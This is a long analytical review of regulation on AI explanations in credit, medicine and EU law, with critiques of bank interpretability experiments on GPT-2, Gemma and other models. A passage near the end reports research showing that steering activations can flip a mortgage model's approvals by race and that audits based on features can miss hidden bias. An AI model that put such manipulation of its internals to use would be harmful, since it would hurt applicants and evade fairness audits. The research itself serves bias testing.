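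The published cases from finance and medicine described so far are demonstrations. Golgoon and colleagues state that they developed no model for any of the uses they describe and worked with no customer data or internal Discover data. Tatsat and Shater made up the loan applications in their bias experiment, and they write that the methods "are not yet widely known or implemented in real-world financial systems". Bahador describes the epilepsy study as a proof of concept in its subtitle. The Barclays team had apparently not heard of the Discover paper, which would be surprising if banks commonly used the techniques.

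Goodfire comes closest to an exception. It says it works with partners to deploy its technology and offers tools for monitoring models in production. Contrary Research reports that early partners saw benefits such as faster audits for personal information. These are commercial claims, though, and the life-science projects Goodfire describes are research collaborations, not clinics using the methods to decide how to treat patients.

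Deployment of interpretability methods in finance, medicine and law is undocumented. It may still be happening, since banks rarely publish how they validate their models. But Deloitte, which is well placed to know, describes banks managing generative AI with more familiar methods that don't require examining a model's activations. They run standard datasets through a model to see whether it behaves as expected, use statistics to approximate what it is doing, and limit what it may output.

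## What regulators require of an explanation

Deloitte expects regulation to make interpretability a practical necessity, but whether it does depends on the rule, because a refused borrower, a bank's validation team, a doctor and a European consumer are entitled to quite different kinds of explanation. Many of the rules changed in 2025 and 2026, so some US guidance that was current when the first finance studies appeared is no longer in force.

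### Reasons for refusing credit

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other traits. It also requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit. Under Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision (*§ 1002.9 Notifications*). A notice of refusal must either give the specific reasons for that individual decision or tell the applicant how to get them.

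The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender does not meet this requirement if it tells applicants only that they fell short of its internal standards or qualifying score. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if its relevance to repayment is unclear.

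But a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It can cite "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The law requires lenders to disclose which inputs mattered, while mechanistic interpretability mostly studies how a model used them, which lenders may leave out.

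One of the commentary's methods for choosing the reasons shows that its drafters had in mind a model that scores each factor separately. The lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and reports the largest shortfalls. Suppose a scorecard gives points for payment history, existing debt and length of residence. Applicants who barely pass average 40, 30 and 10 points, and the refused applicant has 38, 12 and 4. The shortfalls are 2, 18 and 6, so existing debt comes first and length of residence second.

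A neural network has no such list of points. Its inputs interact, so the effect of a debt may depend on everything else in the file. The lender has to estimate each factor's contribution with a separate technique, and the estimate can be wrong. The commentary allows lenders to use any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the scorecard comparison, which is hard to check when there is no scorecard. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) confirms that the duty to give specific and accurate reasons applies to machine-learning models, and suggests that lenders check that an explainability technique is reliable in the setting where they use it.

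The CFPB used to be more explicit about AI. In a 2022 circular, summarised by the law firm Krieg DeVault, it said that a lender cannot excuse non-compliance by claiming that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The CFPB (2023) then said that lenders using AI could not tick a reason on its sample form when none of the listed reasons was accurate. Vague or overly broad reasons broke the law, and in a passage that Compliance Alliance reproduces, the agency applied this rule even when the true factors would surprise the applicant.

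The CFPB has withdrawn both circulars. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* gives May 12, 2025 as the withdrawal date for the first, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second among the 67 documents withdrawn together. The regulation itself still requires specific and accurate reasons and has no exception for opaque models, so the withdrawals matter less than they may appear to. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, also advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in lawsuits, and its advice covers credit discrimination among other subjects (NCLC 2025). Lenders have lost a clear warning that the regulator was watching for this particular failure.

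A later change matters more for research on bias. Since July 21, 2026, Regulation B has not recognised disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral-looking policy can be unlawful because it harms one group more than others. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists this as one of the rule's three changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB had already stopped using the doctrine and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* points out that courts may not accept the new reading.

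The rule probably weakens the case for statistical comparisons between groups more than the case for patching. The Discover team's swap of a woman for a man tests whether a model treats similar cases differently, which is closer to what the CFPB still looks for. But a network's response to the word "woman" is not obviously evidence that anyone intended to discriminate.

### Models inside banks

Bank supervisors instead want assurance that a model as a whole is fit for its job. For fifteen years the standard American text was SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter on "model risk", the harm that can follow when a bank relies on a faulty or misused model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it on April 17. The Fed issued the new guidance with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the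 Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The explanation goes first to experts inside the bank, whose work the guidance calls "effective challenge". They know enough to criticise a model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get it changed. They check whether the design makes sense, compare the model's outputs with what happened, and monitor it after launch. The guidance allows that a theoretical justification of the design may be impractical for some models, and that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may serve better. It doesn't define "interpretability measures", so a bank could presumably offer either a patching study or a simple ranking of the inputs.

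Two other provisions make this opening much narrower. One, a footnote, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". GPT-2 and Gemma, the models in the Discover and Barclays studies, are generative, so the new guidance, though it mentions interpretability, does not apply to the kind of model on which banks' researchers have tried mechanistic methods. Banks are supposed to work out suitable controls for those models themselves.

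Under the other provision, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for doing so. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC also adopted stricter standards for issuing supervisory warnings. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes the standards as turning examiners' attention to material financial risks and away from process and documentation, and a missing interpretability report is, on its face, a documentation problem.

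The OCC partly filled the gap for generative AI on November 4, when it issued a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the US government's new name for all AI. According to its text (OCC, 2026), the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, and it covers credit decisions among other uses. It bases the strength of a bank's controls on what could go wrong rather than on how sophisticated the technology is, so a simple rule-based program that can move money may need stronger controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

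Under the OCC's framework, explainability is one of several factors a bank could weigh when it classifies a use as more or less risky, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework also recognises that AI's opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, but it creates no new expectations for banks. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that it does nothing about models that turn down creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, along with independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already requires lenders to give reasons for adverse credit decisions, so the dispute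 is about whether bank examiners will check those reasons.

SR 26-2 acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methods from banks that buy their models, but it still treats understanding a model's design as sound practice. A bank cannot use activation patching to gain that understanding if the vendor does not give it access to the model's internals.

### Medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mostly looks at whether a medical device works. The manufacturer of an AI device that needs review has to show that the device is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The manufacturer gives its explanation to the agency, and the explanation covers the whole product. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA suggested that manufacturers describe the model, the data behind it and its performance in different groups of patients.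 If that evidence is inadequate, the device fails review even if its manufacturer understands the network well.

In 2024 the FDA joined the Canadian and British regulators in publishing guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning devices. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic, meaning how it reached a result. The qualification "when available" implies that a device can be acceptable even if nobody can explain its results.

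Clinical decision support is different, because here the law makes an explanation a condition of escaping regulation. This is software that gives a doctor recommendations about a patient. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software is not a medical device at all if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
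3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition gives the doctor something to check in each case. Software that fails it is still legal but counts as a device, which the FDA may regulate. The FDA's 2022 guidance on the exemption suggested a plain-language summary of the method, the data and the clinical validation, along with the relevant facts about the patient. A colleague defending a recommendation would offer roughly the same information. The agency revised its guidance in January 2026, but guidance cannot remove a condition that Congress wrote into the statute.

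The first condition excludes a large part of medical AI from the exemption, however interpretable it is. The maker of a program that reads X-rays, for example, cannot avoid regulation by explaining the program's output more clearly.

### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) sets out the relevant articles. Article 22 allows such decisions only on certain grounds, such as explicit consent or a contract, and lets people challenge the result and ask for a human to intervene. Articles 13 to 15 entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

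Prajescu and Confalonieri describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used an opaque algorithm to look for fraud. It was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, and the authorities made families repay money because of those suspicions. People in that position need an explanation they can use to challenge the decision, and a technically complete description of the algorithm might not give them one.

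In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the right to an explanation of an automated credit check in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month because the check found that she could not be relied on to pay. She asked how it had reached that result. The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

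In its ruling, the court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her personal data would have changed the outcome. A complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step in the process would not be concise or intelligible enough. A company that believes disclosure would reveal its trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

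The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The system's maker must supply instructions that cover its capabilities and limitations and help the organisation using it to interpret its output. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand it well enough to do their job. Article 86 entitles a person seriously affected by a decision made using such a system to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role the AI played and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system must provide this explanation, rather than the system's maker.

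Most of this does not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and the later one covers AI built into products already subject to EU safety rules. Prajescu and Confalonieri had expected Article 86 to take effect in August 2027. The article covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably be of little use to a refused borrower until the high-risk rules apply. In late 2026, the GDPR, as the court interpreted it in C-203/22, is still the law that matters most to such a borrower.

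### Would "head 10.2 matters" satisfy anyone?

Golgoon and colleagues singled out attention head 10.2 (head 2 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small) as one of the parts of interest in their fair-lending experiments. If a lender used a model like this to refuse a loan, and patching this head changed the answer substantially, that would show that the head matters for this answer.

An attention head would not be an acceptable reason in a Regulation B notice because it is not a factor in anyone's application. The lender would have to discover what information the head carries, perhaps a mention of an overdue balance, and then show that this was a principal reason for the decision and not just one of many influences. The lender could put "overdue balance" in the notice, but could have discovered the same thing without patching, by removing the overdue balance from the application and running the model again.

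The head could be more useful for checking reasons the lender obtained in some other way. If the notice gives low income as a reason, but patching every part of the network that carries income leaves the answer unchanged, the notice may well be inaccurate. This check would help a lender, because Regulation B requires accuracy. It would also take far more work than identifying one head, because the researcher would have to rule out backup heads.

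A bank's validators could file the finding as evidence about the model's design. They would want to know what the head does, whether it does so for all kinds of applicants, and what happens when the economy changes. They could not learn any of this from one head on one set of prompts. SR 26-2 would not apply to the model anyway, because it is generative. The finding would be neither necessary nor sufficient for the bank to pass.

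Suppose the same finding came from a hospital model that recommends treatments based on patients' notes. A doctor needs to see the test results and guidelines behind a recommendation to independently review its basis, and the number of an attention head doesn't provide them. An FDA reviewer would look first at how the model performed on patients. The finding might help a manufacturer argue that its model relies on signs of disease rather than a quirk of the hospital's paperwork, but only after someone had established what the head responds to.

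The European court's suggestion resembles the pair of prompts in a patching experiment. "With €300 more in monthly income, you would have got the contract" describes such a pair, and it would probably satisfy the court if it is true of the person who asked. The refused customer does not need the patching itself, which is the mechanistic part. Under C-203/22, "head 10.2 matters" would fail for the same reason as the formula. It would also fail under Article 86, because a customer would not recognise a head as one of the main elements of a decision.

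These verdicts all concern the finding by itself. If a researcher also showed what the head represents and that the result holds for other inputs, a validator or a device manufacturer could use the finding. The borrower and the doctor would still need it translated into facts about the application or the patient.

### Do regulators mention mechanistic methods?

No binding rule in the United States or the EU appears to specifically require banks or hospitals to use activation patching, SAEs or circuit analysis. The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, advises financial supervisors around the world. The summary of its 2025 paper on AI explainability, *Managing explanations*, refers to "explainability techniques" in general and does not single out any mechanistic ones. It describes the techniques as prone to inaccuracy, instability and misleading results.

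The paper finds that only a few national authorities have issued specific guidance on model risk. Much of the existing guidance only implies a need for explainability, through rules on documentation, validation and review, which would be hard for complex AI models to meet. The paper suggests that regulators may have to let banks use models that perform well but are hard to explain, with safeguards to compensate. For instance, if a model helps determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict it to certain types of risk or set a floor under its results.

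Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, takes explainability more seriously than most regulators. It made explainability a key point for banks in a December 2024 communication, according to cdbf.ch's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss legal commentary. The commentary defines the term as the ability to explain how a system works and why it produced a given result. The first part, explaining how a system works, is the closest any of these texts comes to describing the purpose of mechanistic interpretability, but it doesn't specify a method.

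Regulators may demand more. When the OCC announced the new model risk guidance in April 2026, it said that the three US bank regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI, which the guidance does not cover. Banks and interpretability companies could use the consultation to argue for mechanistic evidence. They would have to show that their methods avoid the faults that *Managing explanations* finds in existing techniques, and attribution patching would be a poor first candidate.

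## Interpretability experiments in banking

Golgoon and colleagues ran two experiments on GPT-2 Small, both small enough to check by hand. Their evidence for attention head 10.2 comes from four pairs of short texts about loans. Tatsat and Shater, at Barclays, tried many more ideas but did little testing of each. Other researchers, including two at the Bank of England, have since run finance experiments with much better controls, though not on any system that a bank is known to use.

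### Eight complaints with the same answer

Golgoon and colleagues studied how a language model recognises a complaint that may point to illegal discrimination. They wrote templates for three kinds of compliance problem (unwanted sales calls, unfair or deceptive treatment, and discriminatory lending), but their experiments cover only lending. Two of Discover's lawyers commented on the paper.

In the first test, the model reads a complaint followed by a question. In one prompt, a customer objects that the company is denying a payment plan "because I'm on unemployment", and the question is whether this is a fair lending violation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The logit difference between "Yes" and "No" averages 0.81 over eight such prompts, or odds of about 2.25 to 1 in favour of "Yes".

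The team counts "Yes" as the correct answer to all eight prompts. None contains a complaint that should get a "No", such as one about a broken website or a rude agent, so the test can't show whether the model can tell fair lending complaints from other kinds. A model that answered "Yes" to every question of this form would do just as well. The scores suggest that the model does this, because those for complaints about race, disability, single motherhood and unemployment all fall between 0.72 and 0.89.

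GPT-2 Small also barely answered the question. It assigned 2.4 to 3.6 per cent of the total probability to "Yes" and 1.1 to 1.5 per cent to "No", leaving about 95 per cent for other words. On the indirect object task, Wang and colleagues found that the same model gave the right name an average probability of 49 per cent.

The team then used direct logit attribution to trace where the preference for "Yes" came from. The preference built up gradually, with large contributions from the feedforward layers (the parts that process one token at a time), especially layers 2 and 4. In the indirect object task, most of the contribution comes from layers 7 to 9. Golgoon and colleagues attribute the difference to compliance being a much more complex task.

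The choice of prompts could also explain it. Because "Yes" is the only answer, the method adds up everything that favours "Yes" over "No", including biases unrelated to the complaint, which could come from anywhere in the network. Running the same analysis on harmless complaints and subtracting the result would have removed these biases. Without that step, it is hard to say how the three heads that contributed most to "Yes" (11.4, 8.9 and 6.3) or the three that contributed most to "No" (0.6, 11.0 and 10.7) relate to lending.

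### From 47 to 52 per cent

The patching test is better designed, because the two prompts in each pair should have different answers. In one clean prompt, James has a credit score of 600 and qualifies for a loan of $80,000. Mary has the same income and a score of 800, but qualifies for only $40,000. The model must say whether this is a gender-based fair lending violation. The corrupted prompt changes Mary to Joe and "She" to "He", so the answer should change from "Yes" to "No". The other three pairs replace James with Dan, Sam or Tim.

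| First applicant | Logit difference with Mary | Logit difference with Joe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| James | 0.010 | −0.207 | 0.217 |
| Dan | 0.093 | −0.101 | 0.194 |
| Sam | 0.164 | −0.072 | 0.236 |
| Tim | 0.088 | −0.080 | 0.168 |
| Mean | 0.089 | −0.115 | 0.204 |

All four pairs move in the right direction and by similar amounts, so the model probably does respond to the swap. But the response is tiny. If "Yes" and "No" are the only options, a logit difference LD gives "Yes" a probability of

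$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-LD}}$$

This comes to 52 per cent for the mean clean prompt and 47 per cent for the mean corrupted one. With James and Mary it is 50.2 per cent, which is close to chance. In the indirect object tutorial, the logit difference goes from −3.55 to 3.55, so the probability of the right name against the wrong one goes from 3 to 97 per cent. The gap in logit difference is about 35 times as large as Discover's.

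The patching score doesn't show how small these effects are, because it divides each effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. A head with a score of 0.5 on the indirect object task changes the logit difference by 3.55. In the Discover test, a head with the same score changes it by only 0.10, or about 2.5 percentage points of probability. Golgoon and colleagues describe several heads as having "very large positive scores", which is accurate on this scale, but the model would behave almost the same without those heads. The team seems to have noticed the problem, since it plans to find prompts with large logit differences in future work.

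Patching the residual stream pointed to five places in the text: the two mentions of Mary, the word "She", the word "gender" in the question, and the end. Four of these follow from the setup, because the prompts differ at both mentions of Mary and at "She", and the model gives its answer at the end. The prompts also differ at the second name in the sentence about income, because the corrupted version puts James first. The setup doesn't explain the role of "gender", which suggests that the model connects the question to the applicant's sex in some way, though not necessarily by working out that somebody has treated her unfairly.

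### Discrimination or a woman's name?

A person would spot the problem in Mary's case because she has the better credit score and the smaller loan. None of the eight texts in the patching test changes the credit scores or loan amounts. A model that was slightly more likely to answer "Yes" whenever a question about gender followed a woman's name would have produced the same data as a model that applied the law.

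Two extra sets of prompts could have separated these explanations. In one, Mary would get the $80,000 and James the $40,000, so that the loans match the credit scores and nobody has grounds for complaint. In the other, Anna would replace James, so that both applicants are women and sex can't explain the difference in loans. If the same heads pushed towards "Yes" in both cases, they would be responding to the name.

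Wang and colleagues had already published a list of the heads that handle names in this same model, which also provides some evidence from outside the study. The table compares their list with every head in the last three layers that the Discover team identified by patching.

| Head | Result in the Discover patching test | Role in the indirect object circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | Pushes towards "No" | Name mover |
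| 9.9 | Important for the information it moves | Name mover |
| 10.2 | Pushes towards "Yes" | Backup name mover |
| 10.6 | Pushes towards "No" | Backup name mover |
| 10.7 | Pushes towards "Yes" | Negative name mover |
| 10.10 | Important for the information it moves | Backup name mover |
| 11.3 | Pushes towards "Yes" | None |
| 11.10 | Important for the information it moves | Negative name mover |

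Seven of the eight are name-handling heads. Only 13 of the 36 heads in those layers are on the list, so picking eight at random would yield seven or more about once in 740 tries. In the first layer, the team singled out heads 0.1, 0.5 and 0.10. Two of these, 0.1 and 0.10, are also on the list, as heads that detect repeated words.

The details of head 10.2 also fit this explanation. The Discover team found that the head matters because of the information it moves, not where it attends. Wang and colleagues describe it as attending equally to both names in a sentence and copying both. Replacing Joe with Mary must change what such a head copies, and a small part of that change could easily alter the scores for "Yes" and "No" enough to account for the total effect of 0.2.

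Name copying doesn't fully explain the result, however. If it did, the heads that copy a woman's name would have the opposite effect from the heads that suppress it. Heads 9.6 and 10.6, which copy names, do have the opposite effect from head 10.7, which suppresses them. But head 10.2 also copies names, and its effect is in the same direction as that of 10.7.

Head 10.7 was among the three heads that counted most against "Yes" in the first test, but it counted strongly in favour of "Yes" in the patching test. Both results can be correct, because the first test measures what a head adds directly to the answer, while the second measures the effect of a change, including effects that pass through later layers. The two tests also used different prompts. Wang and colleagues saw the same head switch from hurting the right answer to helping it within a single task, after they disabled the main name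 movers. Golgoon and colleagues report both of their results without trying to reconcile them, and their abstract lists 10.7 only as a positive head. A compliance officer who read the abstract would think that 10.7 detects fair lending violations, when half of the evidence is against this.

### How Barclays redefined attribution patching

Tatsat and Shater ran a patching experiment on the same model with eight prompts about general financial knowledge. One of them is "If a company's revenue grows steadily, its stock price will likely", where the correct answer is "increase" rather than "decrease". Heads 8.5, 10.5 and 10.7 supported the right answers, while 9.4 and 9.6 worked against them.

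Heads 9.6 and 10.7 therefore appear in both banks' patching tests with the same signs. The Barclays prompts mention no people, so neither names nor discrimination can explain the overlap. Perhaps these heads influence many kinds of answer in GPT-2 Small, in which case neither team has found anything specific to finance. Tatsat and Shater, who believed their study was the first of its kind in finance, don't discuss the overlap.

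Tatsat and Shater call their experiment attribution patching, but they use that name for two things other than the method Nanda introduced, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of a patch. They define the term as running the model on a clean text, altering or removing part of the text, running the model again, and seeing how much the output changes. They compare this to established techniques for scoring inputs. This test requires no access to the inside of the model, and elsewhere in the paper they class this kind of test as behavioural and criticise it for giving little insight into a model's internal structure.

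The paper describes the experiment itself differently, as copying activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, which is ordinary activation patching. Neither description mentions a gradient.

Because of this mix-up, a bank's validator who followed the definition would test the model from the outside and report having looked inside it. A validator who knew the usual meaning would assume that the head scores are rough estimates, when they are apparently direct measurements and so more trustworthy than the name implies.

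The paper's example of a prompt pair is a bigger problem. The two prompts differ only in the last word, which is "increase" in the clean text and "decrease" in the corrupted text. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so when it predicts the last word, its input is the same in both runs. All the activations up to that point are equal, a patch changes nothing, and the denominator of the patching score is zero. The published heatmap isn't blank, so either the experiment differed from the printed example or it measured the output after the model had processed the answer. A more useful pair would have changed "grows" to "shrinks".

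The other experiment on GPT-2 uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to each earlier layer to show what the model would have predicted there. After "With good earnings the stock price of company will likely", the early layers favour "fall" over "rise", and the later ones favour "rise". Tatsat and Shater interpret this as the deeper layers refining the model's prediction. A prompt about recession risk gave the opposite outcome, which is reassuring, but two prompts are too few to count as a test.

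### Labels, headlines and a bias ratio

The rest of the Barclays study uses SAEs trained on Google's Gemma models. To find out what a feature means, Tatsat and Shater prompt the model to define the word "X" while they increase that feature's activation at the position of the X. The resulting definition describes the concept that the feature pushes the model towards. This method gave credit risk for feature 471 and "To give, yield, or produce" for feature 2691. The team connects the second definition to financial outputs, although it isn't specific to finance.

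In one experiment, Tatsat and Shater used features that were active on news headlines to predict whether a share price would rise or fall. The predictor was a decision tree, which sorts headlines by a series of yes-or-no questions. According to Oren Bochman's notes on Tatsat's April 2026 talk about the work, the data covered about ten years and the team extracted around 200 features. The paper names a measure of accuracy but doesn't report a result for it or state whether the test headlines were later than the training headlines.

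That omission matters because ticker symbols were among the most important features. If a company's shares rose for most of the decade, a tree can do well by identifying the company from its ticker, which doesn't help an investor predict next year's price. Gemma's training data may also have included text about some of the price movements.

The bias experiment is closer to the Discover study. Tatsat and Shater made up a few prejudiced sentences about loan applicants and noted which features were strongly active on them. For a new text, they compute a "bias ratio", the share of these bias-related features among all the active ones, and flag the text if the ratio exceeds a threshold. They report the results for five sentences:

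| Subject of the sentence | Bias ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A single mother with irregular income is a high risk | 0.405 | Flagged |
| Men of a certain age repay more responsibly than women | 0.395 | Flagged |
| The lender refuses a loan because female entrepreneurs often default | 0.364 | Flagged |
| An applicant has a stable job and a good credit score | 0.283 | Approved |
| The assessment uses income and debt-to-income ratio | 0.250 | Approved |

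The ratio sorts all five sentences correctly, but random scores would rank the three prejudiced ones highest one time in ten. Only those three mention sex, so a simple search for the words "mother", "male" and "female" would sort them equally well. To show that the ratio detects prejudice, the team would need to test harmless sentences about women, such as one that recommends approval for a single mother with a steady income. It would also need to test sentences it hadn't used when choosing the features and the threshold.

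Even the most neutral sentence gets a ratio of 0.25, so the set of bias features must be very broad. The heading mentions bias reduction as well as detection, but the experiment doesn't reduce bias. It screens text somebody else wrote and doesn't test whether a model's own lending decisions are fair.

### The 20 per cent trigger

Language models sometimes invent facts, and one remedy is to retrieve relevant documents and have the model answer from them. Retrieval takes time, so it helps to know when the model needs it. Tatsat and Shater picked two features with labels related to finance and measured their share of all feature activity while the model answered. If the share was below 20 per cent, the system retrieved filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and answered again. Tatsat and Shater say they chose the 20 per cent threshold for illustration.

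They demonstrate it on a single question, about the deadline for a form that companies file after a major event. Without retrieval, the model's answer is that the deadline is typically four business days. With retrieval, the answer is four business days for most events, with some exceptions and a cited source. The second answer is more useful, but the first was not a hallucination, so the example doesn't show that the trigger can detect hallucinations.

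Comparing answers with and without retrieval also shows only that documents help, not that the trigger works. To test the trigger, the team would have to show that answers below 20 per cent are wrong more often than answers above it, or that the system does better than one that retrieves documents equally often but at random.

The reasoning behind the trigger is also doubtful. Finance features respond to financial language, which a confident false statement about filing deadlines has plenty of. Low activity could just mean that the answer is about something else. The labels are a weak safeguard too, since the 15 features listed for the financial domain include one for cholesterol-lowering drugs and one for conversations in online forums.

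### Steering towards credit risk

The steering experiment is the strongest in the Barclays paper because it uses a large set of sentences with human labels. Annotators had sorted statements about companies into five categories, from very negative to very positive, by what they implied about a company's financial health or ability to keep repaying debt. Tatsat and Shater asked Gemma-2B to do the same, first without steering and then with feature 471 raised.

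The number of "very positive" statements that the model labelled correctly rose from 654 to 953. Most of the gain came from a drop in the number it mislabelled as "somewhat positive", from 769 to 473. Among the very positive statements given one of those two labels, the share labelled correctly rose from 46 to 67 per cent.

Steering seems to have done more than make the model's labels more positive overall. That would have corrected the labels on many very positive statements but spoiled others. Neutral statements wrongly labelled "somewhat positive" fell from 132 to 36, and the team reports better accuracy in every category. A general upward shift could hardly do that, so this result deserves to be taken more seriously than the others.

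It is still unclear how much of the effect is due to feature 471 itself. The team doesn't report what happens when it raises a random feature by the same amount, and any disturbance might make the model less likely to default to "somewhat positive". The team also doesn't say whether it chose the steering strength on one set of sentences and tested it on another.

Tatsat and Shater argue that steering can replace careful prompting and expensive further training, but they don't test it against either. The most important missing comparison is with a better prompt. The annotators were judging financial health and debt repayment, but the model was prompted only to rate the sentence's sentiment. Steering towards credit risk may have made up for that missing instruction. If so, adding a line about creditworthiness to the prompt might have worked just as well, and a bank could do that with any commercial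 model.

They warn that there are no agreed benchmarks for judging interpretability in finance, that too much steering can have unintended effects, and that finding an influential head doesn't always show how a credit score affected the decision. They say banks would still need traditional methods to show that. According to Bochman, Tatsat presented the same uses in the April 2026 talk and still called the field early-stage. According to the notes, thresholds also need calibration.

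### Equal approval rates and hidden differences

The Barclays bias experiment relies on prejudice showing up as features with recognisable labels. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, looked for such features in a mortgage model and found none, even though other methods suggested that the model encoded race. Both work at the Bank of England, though they do not speak for it in the paper, and a grant for AI safety research paid for some of their computing.

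In one experiment, researchers wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or typically White name. They had Gemma-3-12B, a Google model trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful stereotypes, approve or deny each one. It approved 27.27 per cent of the White-named applications and 27.13 per cent of the Black-named ones. The decision differed in 22 pairs, 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name, so an ordinary audit would find no sign of bias.

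Tripathy and Buckmann then took the average difference between the activations for the two groups. This difference grows through the network until the last layer, where it nearly disappears. To see whether it could matter, they steered with it, adding a multiple of the difference to the activations of individual applications:

$$\tilde{h} = h + d\,\alpha\,\mu$$

Here *h* is the original activation, μ is the average difference, *d* sets the direction and α sets the strength. The researchers took 32 White-named applicants whom the model had approved and shifted the model's activations for them in the Black direction. At a strength of 40 in the middle layers, almost all the approvals became denials. Shifting activations in the White direction for rejected Black-named applicants changed far fewer decisions.

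These results are alarming, but a strength of 40 far exceeds anything in a real application. The average difference between the names is about 1 per cent of the size of the activations, so multiplying it by 40 changes them by about 40 per cent of their size. At its natural strength, the difference left nearly all decisions unchanged. The experiment therefore demonstrates a weakness that an attacker or a careless update might expose, not discrimination in normal use, and Tripathy and Buckmann mostly describe it that way.

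As a control, they repeated the experiment with differences between two sets of White names or two sets of Black names, which flipped far fewer decisions. The bank papers include no comparable control. But these differences are also much smaller, and the formula multiplies them by the same strength, so the control push is weaker as well as in a different direction. Size may also explain why the difference from a late layer works even better when they insert it in the middle of the network, since the late difference is much larger. A push of equal size in a random direction would show how much of the effect depends on race.

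The results only partly carry over to other models. In Qwen2.5-14B, approval rates were again equal and steering again worked unevenly, but this time the decisions for Black-named applicants flipped most easily. Steering mostly broke Llama-3.1-8B, which stopped reliably giving either of the two permitted answers.

For the SAE test, Tripathy and Buckmann searched four layers for features whose activity differed between the groups after allowing for income, credit score and other financial details. The top features had nothing to do with race. Either the model spreads the information over many features, or SAEs with 16,000 features are too small to isolate it. They warn that an audit based on such features could give false reassurance. This is a serious problem for measures like the Barclays bias ratio, which can include only features that somebody has found.

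One proposal is for regulators to ask AI suppliers to show that injecting demographic differences into a model does not change its decisions. Such a rule would need to limit the strength of the injection, since a strong enough one will probably disrupt any model.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) takes the opposite approach and examines only a model's inputs and outputs. It starts from real US mortgage applications and creates pairs that differ only in the neighbourhood's income and minority share. It also tests whether instructions help, such as telling the model to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender could run this kind of audit on a commercial model without seeing its activations, but the audit would miss the hidden differences that concern Tripathy and Buckmann.

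### Information that a model finds but does not use

Investors increasingly ask language models to read company filings and recommend what to do. *Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026) tests whether a fact in the filing affects the recommendation. For each of 12 American companies, Liu and Liu wrote a specific risk disclosure, such as the size of a legal settlement, and measured how much it changed the model's judgement compared with five neutral passages of the same length. The neutral passages provide a baseline for noise, which neither bank paper has.

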